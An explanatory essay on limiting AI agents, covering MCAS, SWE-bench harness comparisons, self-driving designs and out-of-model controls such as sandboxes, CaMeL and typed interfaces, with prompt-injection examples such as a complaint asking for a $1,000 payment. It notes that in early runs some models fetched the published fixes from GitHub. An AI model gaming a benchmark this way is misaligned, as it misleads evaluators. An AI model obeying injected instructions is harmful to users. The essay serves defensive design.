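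About three hours after the managers' approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew. According to Courthouse News, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers and those who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests.

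Boeing's reply may be accurate, but it doesn't address the joint review's criticism. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across several documents and unconnected groups. Some of the certification plans never described the expansion to low speeds. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing, the company that wanted the larger limit. That work included safety assessments covering MCAS that the FAA had originally kept for itself.

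The limit was only one of several causes. KNKT also faulted the airline's maintenance, the crew's actions and a repair company that had supplied the faulty sensor. A limit of 0.6 degrees would have made each movement much easier to correct, but with these other failings the aircraft might still have crashed.

After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and let it activate only once each time they detect a high angle of attack. It also limited every MCAS command so that pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. The last change replaces a fixed limit in degrees with a requirement, similar to the one in Simplex, that the crew can always recover.

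### Limits that do not depend on skill

The stalling angle, the braking distance and the height needed to pull up depend on the machine, its speed and its surroundings. As with the 1951 collision rule, such limits sacrifice less performance as controllers become more skilled. The A320's load limit is different, because an expert might occasionally do better without it. The limit on MCAS came to depend on the pilot's skill, because it was safe only if the pilot noticed the problem and reacted quickly. A pilot's attention can get worse as the automation gets better.

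Better models can also affect a limit of the first kind, by acting faster or in new ways. Suppose the refund shop must keep $20,000 in its account to pay wages. Its agent can make 20 refunds a minute of up to $500 each, nobody can recall a payment, and code checks the balance once a minute. The agent could spend $10,000 between checks, so the code has to stop it whenever a check finds less than $30,000. A new model that works twice as fast raises that figure to $40,000, though better judgement alone doesn't change it. If the new model can also issue gift cards, which don't reduce the balance until customers spend them, the shop needs a different check, even if every refund the model makes is correct.

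## 2024 to 2026: Models take over the choice of steps from code

Code can set hard limits on what an agent may do, such as the shop's minimum balance, and it can also decide what a model does next. In many early systems built on language models, a programmer wrote the steps and the model only carried them out. Between 2024 and 2026, developers of software-repair tools let the model choose most of the steps, and some makers of self-driving cars did something similar.

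### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering post from December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code fixes the path through a task and calls the model at set points. In an agent, the model chooses a step and a tool, then uses the result to choose the next step.

The refund shop could build either a workflow or an agent. In a workflow, the model would classify each message as a refund request, a technical problem or a general question. For a refund request, code would fetch the order, prompt the model to judge whether the complaint is justified, and then prompt it to draft a reply. An agent would get a goal and the same tools. It might skip the order lookup for a customer who only wants the returns address, or look up three earlier orders because something seems odd. The $500 cap could be the same in both designs, since it applies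 to the payment and not to the steps before it.

Anthropic advised developers to use the simplest design that works. Workflows are predictable and suit well-defined tasks. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps, but they cost more and their errors can compound. Errors should become less of a concern as models improve, but a workflow could still be the better choice for its predictability and lower cost, even with an excellent model.

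### A fixed pipeline for repairing software

The best record of the change comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A system receives a report and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes make hidden tests pass. Researchers mostly use two subsets: Lite, with 300 tasks, and Verified, with 500 tasks that people have checked.

By mid-2024 many teams were building agents for these tasks. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether agents were necessary. They argued that the models of the time easily got lost among so many possible actions, could take 30 or 40 turns over one problem, and were poor at noticing their own early mistakes. Their system, Agentless, therefore never lets the model choose the next step:

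1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, and a text search adds others.
2. The model narrows these down to particular functions, and then to the places to edit.
3. The model writes 40 candidate fixes.
4. The model writes tests that should reproduce the reported problem.
5. Code runs these tests and the project's existing ones, filters the candidates by the results, and selects the most common fix among those left.

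With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32%) at about $0.70 each. Agentless fixed more tasks than any open-source agent. Among the open-source agents that also used GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover-v2 fixed 92 and Moatless fixed 74. Some commercial agents did better, including one with GPT-4o that fixed 114. The best commercial agent fixed 129. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate how well GPT-4o and its successor o1 could code.

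It is less clear that the fixed order is why Agentless did well. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, it fixed 77 tasks when it chose among the candidate fixes by majority vote alone, 81 when it also used the project's existing tests, and 96 when it added newly written tests. An agent could also write 40 fixes and test them. The result better supports the weaker claim that letting a 2024 model choose its own steps gained little.

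Fixed pipelines stayed competitive for about another year. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) classified the 178 entries submitted to Lite and Verified by July 2025. On Verified, a later version of Agentless scored 50.8%, and another fixed-order pipeline, with an agent inside one of its steps, scored 68.2%. The best entry of any design scored 75.2%. Martinez and Franch found that no single architecture was consistently best. The first entry from the company nFactorial used a fixed sequence of three phases and scored 25.8%, but in its later entries the agent controlled the sequence.

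### A harness of a hundred lines

SWE-agent, from Princeton University, was one of the first agents for these tasks. In March 2024 it solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. Its developers put much of their effort into special commands that made it easier for a model to view and edit files.

In July 2025 the team behind SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model one tool, the bash command line. The harness runs whatever command the model writes, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next one. SWE-bench lists mini-SWE-agent's score at release as 65% on Verified with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The full SWE-agent had reached 66% by then. On PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the developers say of the tools and interfaces of 2024 that "a lot of this is not needed at all" now that models are more capable. They also report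 a score of 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The scores kept rising. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on most of Verified. The model solved 93.1% of a large random sample that excluded the 45 hardest tasks, and 37 of those 45, which works out to about 92% overall.

This comparison is rough. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the model passes its commands differently in version 2. The tasks are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Still, the harness stayed so small that it is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 65% to 92%.

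### Separating the model from the harness

Most leaderboard entries can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because teams usually submit a model in only one harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026; "scaffold" is another word for harness) tried to separate them statistically for 166 runs on Verified. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in a single harness, so the most informative runs were the 35 in which ten models and ten harnesses overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

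Bulut's data also include a case where the better harness depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with the same agent, but 38% to 39% with Agentless and AutoCodeRover. We would expect this if some models need more direction than others, but it is only one case, and AutoCodeRover is not a fixed pipeline.

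In a controlled comparison, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with special tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old conversation. The third, mini-SWE-agent, has none of these. The table gives results, averaged over repeated runs, for the four models they tested on the larger set of tasks.

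| Share of tasks solved | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Within mini-SWE-agent, the strongest model beat the weakest by 22 points. Changing the harness but keeping the same model changed the score by at most about 9 points, and usually much less. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored 0.2 points apart. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness.

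The 9-point gap arose because Qwen3.8-27B's answers sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so a company can't assume that a harness that did badly with one model will do badly with the next.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the model again mattered several times as much as the harness. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The percentages are far lower than Bulut's because they describe single attempts, where task difficulty matters most.

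Harnesses differ more in cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that switching harness changed the success rate by 0 to 8 points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and that customers pay for.)

None of this directly compares a workflow and an agent that both use a strong model. Liu and Han's results show that elaborate code adds little to an agent's ability to repair software in 2026, but the model chooses the steps in all three of their harnesses. A pipeline like Agentless might do very well with Opus 5.5, and their results don't rule that out.

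### What developers removed and what they kept

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described successive versions of a harness for building whole applications. Three copies of Claude shared the work, and code determined which one ran next. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the program, and an evaluator tried it out and reported faults.

An earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it judged to be the limit of its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The harness therefore periodically cleared the conversation and started a new copy of the model with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, so the engineer removed the resets. The next version of the harness still made the builder work on one feature at a time. After Opus 4.6 came out, the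 engineer removed that rule, and the builder then worked coherently for more than two hours.

The engineer kept the planner because without it the builder attempted a less ambitious program. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work at the end instead of after every feature. In a music program, it found that the record button recorded nothing. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth using only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do harder tasks reliably alone than earlier models could.

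The engineer had first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once. This gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time. The account is based on a handful of long runs at the company that makes the models, and the results were judged partly by taste.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fairly similar findings from a more systematic test. It tested four models, including three sizes from one family, in a harness whose parts could be switched on and off. One part kept a written plan and showed it to the model at every turn. This helped weaker models solve more tasks, because they kept going long enough to attempt a fix. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with the plan as without it, but the plan made them cheaper to run by cutting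 out repeated checks. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were bad at using the command line, while models that were good at it worked well with bash alone, at a lower cost.

The plan is therefore another piece of code that can stay useful after its original purpose is gone. A developer who tested only accuracy would delete it when a stronger model arrived, and might then pay more for every task.

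The need for some harness code depends more on the size of the context window than on the model's judgement. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a password-recovery task in which two harnesses ran almost the same command and got about 6 megabytes of output. One harness added all of it to the conversation, which became too long for the model, and the attempt failed. The other, Claude Code, kept the full output in a file and gave the model only an excerpt, and the attempt succeeded. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) studied a window of only 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the same model's complete fixes from 43 to 72 out of 169. Like the braking distance in the last section, window size is a physical quantity. Larger windows reduce the need for this code, but better judgement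 does so only if the model learns to avoid printing so much.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight" and describes a system that lets developers replace the loop that calls the model. Around that loop, the company expects to keep a permanent log of events and a separate place for the model to run code, with passwords and access keys stored out of the model's reach. Keeping them out of reach is a security limit, which the next section covers.

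Developers haven't necessarily ended up with less code overall. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source harnesses that averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. It tested 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks. The code grew, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, but the success rate did not improve significantly. A test with 50 tasks could miss a gain of a few percentage points, but the result suggests that a harness can keep growing after the extra code stops helping the model solve problems.

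### Where rules about procedure still help

Several teams in 2026 got better results by restricting an agent's steps. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works out the grammar of a specialised query language, the formal rules for which queries are valid. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, chooses among a few actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing it or adding an example.

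Code checks each choice against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, next or eventually happen. One rule prevents the agent from retesting a grammar until the examples change. If the model picks a forbidden action, the code makes it choose again. Otherwise, the agent can take any action in any order.

The efficiency rules made the agent 3.8 times as fast, with no statistically significant loss of precision (the share of queries accepted by the grammar that were valid). Part of the speedup was guaranteed, because one of the rules was a time limit. For one of the three languages, the grammars accepted an average of 18% of valid queries with the rules, compared with 56% without them, so the rules may have made some grammars less complete.

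Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) added rules in *RunAgent* for a different reason. They observed that a model told to do something for every item in a list often does it for only some. Their system lets people write plans in ordinary language with a few reserved words, like IF, GOTO and FORALL. When a step begins with FORALL, the program goes through the items one by one and calls the model for each. On tests of planning and science problems, RunAgent did better than models working alone. But it also checks every step, runs code for calculations and filters old conversation, so we can't tell how much the reserved words contributed.

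This looks like a weakness that better models won't have, so FORALL may become unnecessary, as Anthropic's resets did. The rule against repeated tests is more likely to last, because it takes almost no work to enforce and doesn't restrict a model that never repeats a test.

In particle physics, Menzo and colleagues want fixed, tested tools for calculations whose method has settled. The agent would still choose which calculations to combine and in what order. Their proposal shows that a model can gain control over the order of steps even as it loses control over how each step is carried out. A tool can reject badly formed requests or prevent the model from writing them. Neither method ensures that a request makes physical sense, so people still have to check how the agent combined the tools. Menzo and colleagues argue that this is good design, but they don't test whether it produces better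 physics.

### The same choice in cars

Self-driving software has gone through a similar change, with higher stakes. For years, Tesla used neural networks mainly to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and hand-written code to decide much of what the car did. In early 2024 it began releasing version 12 of the software to customers. According to the release notes, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

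Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended the choice in 2025 with the example of a large puddle, which a car can drive through or avoid by briefly entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually a bad idea, but it may be sensible if the road ahead is clearly empty. Programmers would struggle to write down every such trade-off, while a network can learn them from human drivers. This is a good argument for letting a network plan the route, but it leaves open whether separate code should be able to stop the car from crossing over when another car is coming.

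Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to many carmakers, published rules for that kind of check in 2017. One gives the minimum safe distance behind another car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The car behind takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or harder. The car in front might brake at up to 8 m/s². The car behind needs 10.4 metres for the response and 46.2 metres to brake, and the car in front needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 31.6 metres. A better planner doesn't change this result, but engineers must choose the assumed braking rates, and cautious choices slow traffic.

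Nvidia takes a third approach. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a system for Mercedes-Benz cars in which a neural network drives when a safety evaluator's confidence in it is high. Otherwise, the car switches to a conventional driving system whose decisions engineers can trace. The system resembles the Simplex design of the 1990s.

All three companies use learned models for decisions that programmers once tried to write rules for. They disagree about whether a separate system should be able to overrule the model. Tesla has published little about how much ordinary code still checks its network's output, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Accident figures can't show which approach is safer, because the cars also differ in their sensors, maps, the roads they use and how closely people supervise them.

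### When a step is also a safeguard

In software repair, most of the code that compensated for weak models by telling them how to work is no longer needed. The special editing commands, the context resets and the one-feature rule all became unnecessary within about two years, and the controlled comparisons suggest that strong models perform almost as well without such help. Some of this code survives because it saves money, and some developers keep writing more of it. For well-defined, repetitive tasks, a workflow may still be cheaper however good the model is.

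The models' skill also did not remove the need to block network access in Liu and Han's experiment. In early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network for all later ones. A more capable model would probably find the published fix more easily, so there would be more reason to keep the block.

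The two kinds of code are easy to confuse when a single line does both jobs. Suppose the shop's old workflow always ran a fraud check before paying a refund. The programmer put the check there because early models left it out. A stronger model almost never does, so the shop replaces the workflow with an agent that chooses when to run the check. But the old workflow also guaranteed that no refund was paid without a check, even if a customer persuaded the model to skip it. The shop loses that guarantee without deciding to, because nobody had listed it as a limit.

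The shop can keep the guarantee without going back to the workflow by having the payment tool refuse any refund unless the records contain a completed fraud check for that order. The agent can then take the steps in any order, as long as the check comes before the refund.

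## 2025 to 2026: Limits enforced outside the model

Engineers can build limits outside the model in several ways. For example, a payment tool can block any refund that lacks a completed fraud check, whatever the model decides. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much ordinary work some of these limits prevent, and whether they prevent less of it when the model is stronger.

### Ways to bound an agent

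The simplest way to enforce a limit outside the model is to withhold a tool. If the refund agent has no tool for paying into a new bank account, it cannot make such a payment, however persuasive a customer is.

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system restricts every program the agent runs. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict sandbox based on common company security rules. In it, the agent has no administrator rights, can connect only to listed internet domains, and can change files only in its own working folders.

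A typed interface accepts only requests of a set form. A refund tool might require an existing order number and an amount between $0 and $500. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a calculator agent that must return a whole number and do nothing else. If a user tells it to delete the server's files first, a check rejects the resulting program before it runs.

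*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a harmless message from one that contains private records. Data-flow rules cover this case by tracking where each piece of information came from and who may see it, which code checks before the message goes out.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this last kind is CaMeL, from the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. It protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or web page. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a language model receives its user's instructions and strangers' text in a single stream, and that nobody has a reliable way to make it obey only the user.

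Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program step by step.
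3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second model, which can read the email but has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from the email, so it inherits the email's tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, code checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows messages only to trusted addresses and this one is unknown, the assistant has to ask the user.

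Text in the email can affect which address the second model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program. Willison proposed the pair of models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that a malicious email could still supply a false address in that design, so they added the tags and policies.

In the refund shop, a complaint might contain an instruction to send $1,000 to the writer's account. The planning model never reads the complaint, so it would not write that payment into the program. But the complaint could still mislead the second model about whether the product was broken. Data-flow rules also don't stop a model from misreading a task or making something up, a limit that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own design in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

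### How much ordinary work CaMeL prevents

CaMeL sets its program before it reads any data, so it struggles with tasks such as carrying out a to-do list that arrives by email. Its policies also block some legitimate actions. According to Davidovich and colleagues, Debenedetti's team reported that CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as many tokens.

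Other groups found larger losses in task completion. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), GPT-5.1 completed 98.4% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 77.0% with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks.

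All three groups were promoting a rival design, and at least one had to adapt CaMeL to its own test, so some of the loss may come from the set-up. Zhou and colleagues, who also have a rival design, provide a more useful comparison. They ran CaMeL with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. The models completed 13 to 17 tasks with the data-flow policies switched off and 4 to 6 with them on. Even if an undefended agent could have completed all 21, the policies accounted for more of the lost tasks than dividing the work between two models did.

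Some limits reduce task completion much less. The first of these studies also tested its own system, Argus, which works inside the operating system and stops a single program or connection while the agent carries on. Argus lowered task completion by an average of 0.7 points across four models. Kairos, which also acts at the system's boundary, completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with one model, against 87.0% without a defence. But attacks designed against Kairos still succeeded 8.8% of the time, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that CaMeL aims for.

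### Whether stronger models lose less

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, compared two designs that apply the same data-flow policies, using four OpenAI models on AgentDojo. FIDES enforces the policies without telling the model what they are. Prudentia also explains them to the model, prompts it to plan within them, and lets it ask the user to vouch for a document. The table also includes a basic agent that asks a person to approve every action with real consequences.

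| Share of tasks completed | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with no human approvals | 50.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| Prudentia, with no human approvals | 42.5% | 59.1% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Basic agent, with unlimited approvals | 72.2% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 72.3% |

GPT-5 in Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 didn't improve the basic agent's results, so general skill at the tasks doesn't explain Prudentia's 30-point gain from the same switch. FIDES gained only 7 points. A stronger model apparently helps much more when it is given the rules and can plan around them from the start. The policies still reduced the number of tasks completed without approvals, since Prudentia with GPT-5 reached 80.0% with unlimited approvals.

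In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend across five models in an extended version of CaMeL. The loss shrank as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest.

Operating-system limits show the same tendency less clearly. Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 models from 2026 a set of 89 command-line tasks, with and without their strict sandbox. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the sandbox forbids. On the other 82, the models scored 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points lower in the sandbox. Among three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, all in the same harness, the strongest lost 3.2 points, the middle one 9.7 and the weakest 12.2. Across all 12 models, the six with the best unrestricted scores lost an average of 6.4 points and the other six lost 10.8.

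Both halves had exceptions, and each model attempted each task only three times, so the researchers warn against ranking models by these losses. They also did not tell the agents about the restrictions. Microsoft's results suggest that telling them might have helped.

Most of the loss came from 32 tasks in which the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked but another permitted one did, such as installing the same software from an approved site. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success on the other 50 fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. Finding another method can also be expensive. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points on the 82 tasks, but its costs rose by 68%.

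A better model can therefore do work that a limit makes harder, but not work that the limit forbids. The refund agent has no permitted way to pay an $800 claim under a $500 cap, however capable its model is. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that arranging groups of agents better reduces the work lost to data-flow rules, but only up to a point.

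### The comparison with operating systems

Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* that the separation between the model and the code that limits it is part of how such systems should work, and not just a temporary measure that companies could plan to remove as models improve. They compare a language model to a processor and the software around it to an operating system. The model belongs to a "probabilistic execution plane", which concerns what the system can compute, while ordinary code forms a "deterministic control plane", which concerns what it should compute. They list permission control among several current bottlenecks that are "not failures of model capability".

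In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a faster processor doesn't remove the need for an operating system that stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Their paper presents a concept and surveys other work but reports no experiments, so it can't show that any particular limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The comparison with operating systems is most convincing for prompt injection. Operating systems keep programs apart partly because the programs come from different people, who may be careless or hostile, and an agent reads text from the same kinds of people. The comparison has no equivalent for a cap that exists only because the model judges complaints badly.

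Computing history also suggests that engineers can move the boundary without removing it. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built Singularity, an experimental operating system that kept programs apart mainly by verifying their code instead of relying on the processor's memory protection. Zhou and colleagues use a related technique for agents.

### A guarantee that holds for any model

In the ELBA system, an agent acts by writing a program in Haskell. A Haskell type describes what kind of value a piece of code produces and what effects it may have on the outside world. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could do anything its type doesn't allow.

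One of their agents compiles lists of academic references, which must contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the list accepts only entries marked as trusted, and only the function that fetches from DBLP can produce that mark. The agent can sort, filter and compare entries freely, but a program that tries to add an invented entry to the list fails the check.

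Zhou and colleagues proved that any property the language guarantees for all programs that pass its type checker also holds when those programs call an agent, if the agent's code passes the same check before it runs. The proof assumes that the model could write any program. The language's guarantee covers any program that passes the check, and the call returns nothing if the program fails. A program may call further agents only to a fixed depth, so the proof starts with programs that make no such calls and works upwards one level at a time.

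Like the safety proof for Simplex, this one holds no matter how good the model is, but it depends on somebody having expressed the right rule as a type. In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 references were false, compared with 19 of the 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The types guarantee that a reference came from DBLP, but not that it is relevant.

ELBA's policies also block legitimate work. The four models each completed 14 to 18 of the 21 messaging tasks without the policies, but only 8 to 10 with them. All four resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks without any policies, so the policies added no visible protection in that test.

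Zhou and colleagues then simulated a worst case in which every attack took over the part of the agent that read it. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks achieved their goal, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. Whether a company should accept that drop depends on how likely it thinks such a takeover is, and the standard attacks provide little evidence about that.

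### Code that is easier to check

Limits can also help whoever reviews an agent's work. In *Steerability via constraints* (2026), Thomas Winninger proposes that software tools enforce strict rules on how agents write code, as companies have long done with human programmers. The tools might require every function to declare exactly what it accepts and returns, and stop code from running if it doesn't.

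Winninger planted 11 flaws in a program of about 500 lines and had a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, look for them. The model found 6 in a loosely written version of the program. It found 9 when the code followed the strict rules, 9 when the model instead had a small tool for looking up documentation, and 10 with both.

Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. The improvement amounts to four flaws, and with an earlier version of its instructions the reviewer got the opposite result, finding 4 of 8 flaws in the strict version and 5 of 8 in the loose one. If the effect is real, it would matter more as models improve, because people and small models will increasingly have to check code written by much more capable models.

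### How an unchanged rule loses force

A rule can stay the same while the risk it allows grows. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $200. During a trial, the agent handles 20 refunds a day, so it can pay out at most $4,000 a day. A year later, a faster model handles 500 a day and could pay out $100,000 under the same cap.

| Most the agent can pay out in a day | At 20 refunds | At 500 refunds |
|---|---|---|
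| $200 cap on each refund | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| The same cap and a $1,000 daily total | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The daily total holds in both cases, but it becomes more restrictive as the work grows. If the average honest refund is $40, 20 a day come to $800, which is within the total. At 500 a day, customers are owed $20,000, and the agent has to stop after 25 refunds. The shop then has to decide openly whether to raise the total or hire people to handle the rest, whereas the per-refund cap lets its exposure rise without anyone deciding it should. The shop could also tie the total to something that doesn't depend on the agent's speed, such as 2% of the previous month's sales.

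A limit on total spending must also cover everything that draws on the same money. Otherwise, ten copies of the agent with a $1,000 allowance each can spend $10,000.

CaMeL's guarantee has a similar gap because it covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it doesn't automatically extend to agents that pass work to each other, even if each one uses CaMeL. Text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as part of its instructions. Their extended version keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own, and none with the extended version. A company that adds a second agent may therefore weaken a limit without changing the code that enforces it.

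CaMeL also checks each use of a tool separately. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some rules concern a whole run, such as a requirement that a security agent resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Blocking individual actions can't ensure that something eventually happens. Their system maps every path the agent's program could take and checks them all against the rule before the program runs. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and tries again. This works because CaMeL writes its program in advance, which also makes some tasks impossible for it.

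### How many responses a rule needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits what a simple rule can control, because a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. If no response has the same result for two different disturbances, a regulator with *r* responses can bring at most *r* of them to the desired result.

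If the shop receives six kinds of complaint that each call for a different remedy, code that can only pay in full or refuse will get at most two of them right. As agents take on more varied work, a short list of rules will cover less of what good service requires. This is a strong argument for leaving such decisions to a model or a person.

The daily spending limit avoids this problem because it controls only one number. Refusing a payment has the same effect on the day's total whatever the complaint was about, so two responses are enough to keep spending under $1,000. Ashby's law therefore implies that a simple limit can hold only simple quantities steady, such as money spent or messages sent, not that a limit must be as complex as the agent.

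Rules about individual actions fall between these cases. Each new way of paying, such as gift cards, needs its own rule unless the shop counts everything of value towards one total.

### A permitted command with the wrong target

Limits on actions can also fail when a permitted action is applied to the wrong target. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer was investigating a fault in the billing system for S3, the company's storage service. The engineer was authorized to run a command that takes servers out of use, and was following an established procedure. According to AWS's published summary, the engineer entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

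Some of those servers supported two other parts of S3, which then needed a full restart. This disrupted S3 in AWS's northern Virginia region for more than four hours, along with many websites and other AWS services that relied on it.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake. The tool also now blocks any removal that would take a part of the system below the minimum capacity it needs. A list of permitted commands would not have helped, because this command belonged on it. Like the shop's $20,000 wage reserve, the minimum protects the condition the system has to stay in, so nobody has to guess which commands might be mistakes.

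A person made this error, so the incident is not evidence of how often models choose the wrong target. But the new check tests the command's effect, so it would work the same way if an agent issued the command.

### The case against fixed rules

Critics have good evidence that fixed rules block legitimate work. The rules also don't account for context. If a faulty batch of kettles entitles 300 customers to a $40 refund on the same day, the $1,000 total stops the agent after 25 refunds, even though a person would see immediately why that day is different.

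Rules also depend on facts that may be uncertain. Code can compare $899 with $500 exactly, but it might have to rely on a model's estimate of whether a file contains private data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested ways of enforcing policies on agents that use a command line. An engine that ignored probabilities often blocked too many legitimate actions, let through too many violations, or did both. Engines that used them did much better. This is a good reason not to force uncertain judgements into yes-or-no rules, but it isn't a reason to avoid a cap on an amount that the code can read directly.

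Upkeep may be the most persistent objection, since somebody has to write CaMeL's policies and revise them as staff, customers and tools change. Willison admires the design but is nervous about requiring ordinary users to think about security policies. He admits that after two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully mastered AWS's access rules. A better model might help draft the policies, but somebody would have to check them. A single cap on total spending needs far less attention, so a company with few people to maintain its rules may do better with a handful of broad limits than with a detailed policy that falls out of date.

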